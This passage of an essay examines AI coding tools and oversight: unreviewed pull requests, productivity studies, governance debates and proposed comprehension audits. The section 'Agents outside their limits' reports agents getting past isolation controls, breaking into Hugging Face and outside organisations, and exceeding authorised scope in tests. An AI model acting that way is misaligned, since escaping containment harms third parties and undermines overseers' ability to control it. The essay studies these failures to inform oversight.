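Reviewers had more trouble keeping up than authors did. The number of pull requests grew 3.1-fold, while the number of reviewers grew 1.5-fold. On these figures, the number of pull requests that no person reviewed grew about ninefold. Many of the remaining human reviews were approvals without comment.

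However, the company didn't reverse changes more often, and developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. Perhaps many of the human reviews had never been necessary. He and colleagues conclude only that there was no sudden drop in quality, because their measures would miss defects that take a long time to cause trouble.

The company was not unusual in skipping outside review. *On Autopilot?* (2026), a study of open-source software, found that 79 per cent of the accepted pull requests that people made with AI received no review or comment from anyone else. Contributors with little previous stake in a project got their AI-assisted changes approved faster than its core members did.

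Even when people produce far more code, they may not finish many more products. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) used data on more than 100,000 developers to study successive generations of AI coding tools. With autocomplete, developers saved 40 per cent more changes to their code. Interactive agents brought the cumulative gain to 140 per cent, and autonomous agents to 180 per cent. But according to MIT Sloan, software releases rose by only 30 per cent. The study also found moderately more new apps in four large app marketplaces, but no increase in total app use.

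Demirer and colleagues attribute the difference to the steps that still depend on people. They estimate that the elasticity of substitution between AI and human effort is 0.25, which means that more of one is a poor replacement for a shortage of the other. A standard formula with this elasticity, if both inputs count equally, is

output = (½*A*⁻³ + ½*H*⁻³)^(−1/3),

where *A* is the work that AI does, *H* is human effort, and both start at 1. If *A* rises to 2.8 and *H* stays the same, output rises by 24 per cent. If *A* becomes infinite, output still rises by only 26 per cent.

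Jebari and Lundborg see this as partly good news, because machines can't get far ahead of people while people remain essential to the work. But the human step that slows production is often also where somebody checks the work. A company can therefore speed up by removing the check, as the one in He and colleagues' study partly did. In their Knight Columbia essay, Narayanan and Kapoor had warned that if a person must approve every AI decision, the approval tends to become a formality, or the company loses out to less careful rivals. They prefer periodic audits, automatic shutdowns and strict limits on what each system can access.

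### Agents outside their limits

Some AI agents did not stay within such limits in 2026. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July had got past controls meant to isolate them from the internet, and they also compromised parts of OpenAI's own research infrastructure. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) acknowledges that these actions didn't fit the goals of the tasks the company had set. Also in July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three outside organisations during badly configured tests.

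OpenAI announced in August that it had paused part of its training for two weeks, and it delayed its largest planned training run until the end of the month. It also said it would rewrite its safety rules. Anthropic paused some of its riskier training for several weeks. In September another OpenAI agent got past a restriction during training, and the company paused more work on its most capable models. It then shelved the release of a model that hadn't reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests.

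People who think organisations can control AI can point out that these companies investigated what had happened and accepted delays to valuable products. If progress is gradual, early failures should also do less harm than later ones and give people a chance to learn, which a sudden explosion might not allow.

The record of detection is less reassuring. According to Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026), Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, but OpenAI did not confirm that its models were responsible until 21 July. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI's technical report showed the company had missed or failed to act on several earlier signs that models were breaking out of their test environments. The September incident came after the August pause, so whatever the company had changed by then was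 not enough to prevent it.

There may be other cases that nobody has noticed. The Institute for Law and AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* mentions two further incidents, from May and June 2026, that became public only later. It warns that companies might not have to report similar cases under European law unless regulators interpret the rules according to their purpose. The ten known incidents could be nearly all of the total or a small fraction of it, and we can't infer which from how the companies responded to them.

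The 2026 record therefore supports Jebari and Lundborg more on correction than on prevention. Organisations stopped agents once they knew what the agents had done, but didn't reliably keep them within bounds, and in the best-documented case the victim raised the alarm.

### The case for ordinary governance

Companies can pause work in days or weeks, whereas governments often take years to pass a law. If AI time horizons doubled every four months, they would grow 64-fold while a law took two years to pass. In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2026), Kapoor and Narayanan argue against relying on emergency powers, although the slow pace of legislation seems to favour such powers.

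Kapoor and Narayanan call a measure more extraordinary the more it restricts people before anyone has shown harm, burdens companies that aren't directly responsible for the harm, or bypasses normal democratic procedures. Their main example is a ban on releasing powerful models. Governments have had some success in limiting the spread of nuclear weapons because enriched uranium is hard to obtain. AI has no equivalent bottleneck, and they think rivals can match the leading systems within months. A government trying to contain dangerous abilities would have to control more and more research and publication, and one cheaper training method could still make those controls fail.

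They would rather invest in resilience, the ability to withstand harm and recover from it. When computer worms began to spread over the internet, software makers improved their products, issued repairs faster and paid people who reported flaws. Governments didn't restrict access to computers. Programs that find security flaws have long been able to check for more of them than any person could, and defenders have benefited because they could use these programs too. Against biological attacks, governments could improve the screening of orders for synthetic DNA, which would help whether or not the attacker had used AI.

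Kapoor and Narayanan admit that the change won't be smooth by default. Schools, hospitals and power grids are poorly defended, and the US government is bad at the ordinary policymaking that resilience requires. They also accept that testing models before release could give defenders useful time. The dispute is therefore partly about how to use a few months' delay.

Their essay, published before the July attack, is about people who misuse AI. Much of it also applies to AI agents that misbehave, because a hospital with secure computers is safer from any intruder. But outside defences don't show whether a model that other models helped to build is sound. Someone inside the AI company, or an auditor with access to it, has to judge that.

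### Losing the ability to judge

The strongest objection to this confidence in ordinary governance is that people who direct AI through other AI may gradually lose the ability to judge its work. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) collects evidence that this has begun. OpenAI's Daniel Selsam wrote that human researchers are "losing the ability and the will to take true ownership" of research that models drive, and that he barely looks at raw code. Another OpenAI researcher said that his colleagues have to ask one copy of GPT-6 Astra to read what another has produced.

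These are remarks by a few employees, but there is also experimental evidence. Bodkin and colleagues cite randomised experiments by Shen and Tamkin in which software developers had to learn an unfamiliar programming library. Those who used AI were worse at understanding the concepts, reading code and finding errors, and on average they weren't significantly faster. Unlike Go professionals, who study with AI but then have to play without it, developers can let AI do the work and never learn to do it themselves.

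Hospital directors already supervise surgeons whose operations they couldn't perform. They rely on qualifications, results and the opinions of other surgeons. Organisations could supervise AI in a similar way, and mathematicians can already use computers to check proofs that nobody understands. But a hospital can find surgeons who trained elsewhere and have no reason to protect a colleague, whereas AI reviewers may share the blind spots of the system they are reviewing. And no one has written a complete definition of a safe AI model, so a computer has nothing as definite as a theorem to check.

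Bodkin and colleagues think the volume of AI output will overwhelm supervisors long before any single piece of it is too difficult for an expert. If so, organisations can still choose to limit how much they accept. The proposed "comprehension audit" would test whether they are doing so. An independent auditor picks a piece of research and questions the people responsible for it, who must explain it without help from AI. If they fail, the company must stop developing that work and stop releasing anything that depends on it until they understand it.

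Auditing every change would be impractical, but a random sample can reveal a widespread problem. If people fail to understand a share *f* of the work, the chance that *n* independent audits find at least one failure is 1 − (1 − *f*)ⁿ. A 99 per cent chance of finding one requires 17 audits if the failure rate is 25 per cent, and 90 if it is 5 per cent.

The audits are still a proposal. Contributors wouldn't have to explain a model's behaviour beyond what the industry generally understands, so they could pass an audit while the model still had a serious hidden flaw. The audits would also slow a company down relative to rivals that didn't adopt them.

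Narayanan and Kapoor expect market forces to favour human control, because poorly controlled AI makes too many errors to be good business. That is plausible when errors appear quickly and are expensive for the company that makes them. But the company in He and colleagues' study replaced much of its human review without having to revert more of its code, so by its usual measures it had no commercial reason to bring the reviewers back.
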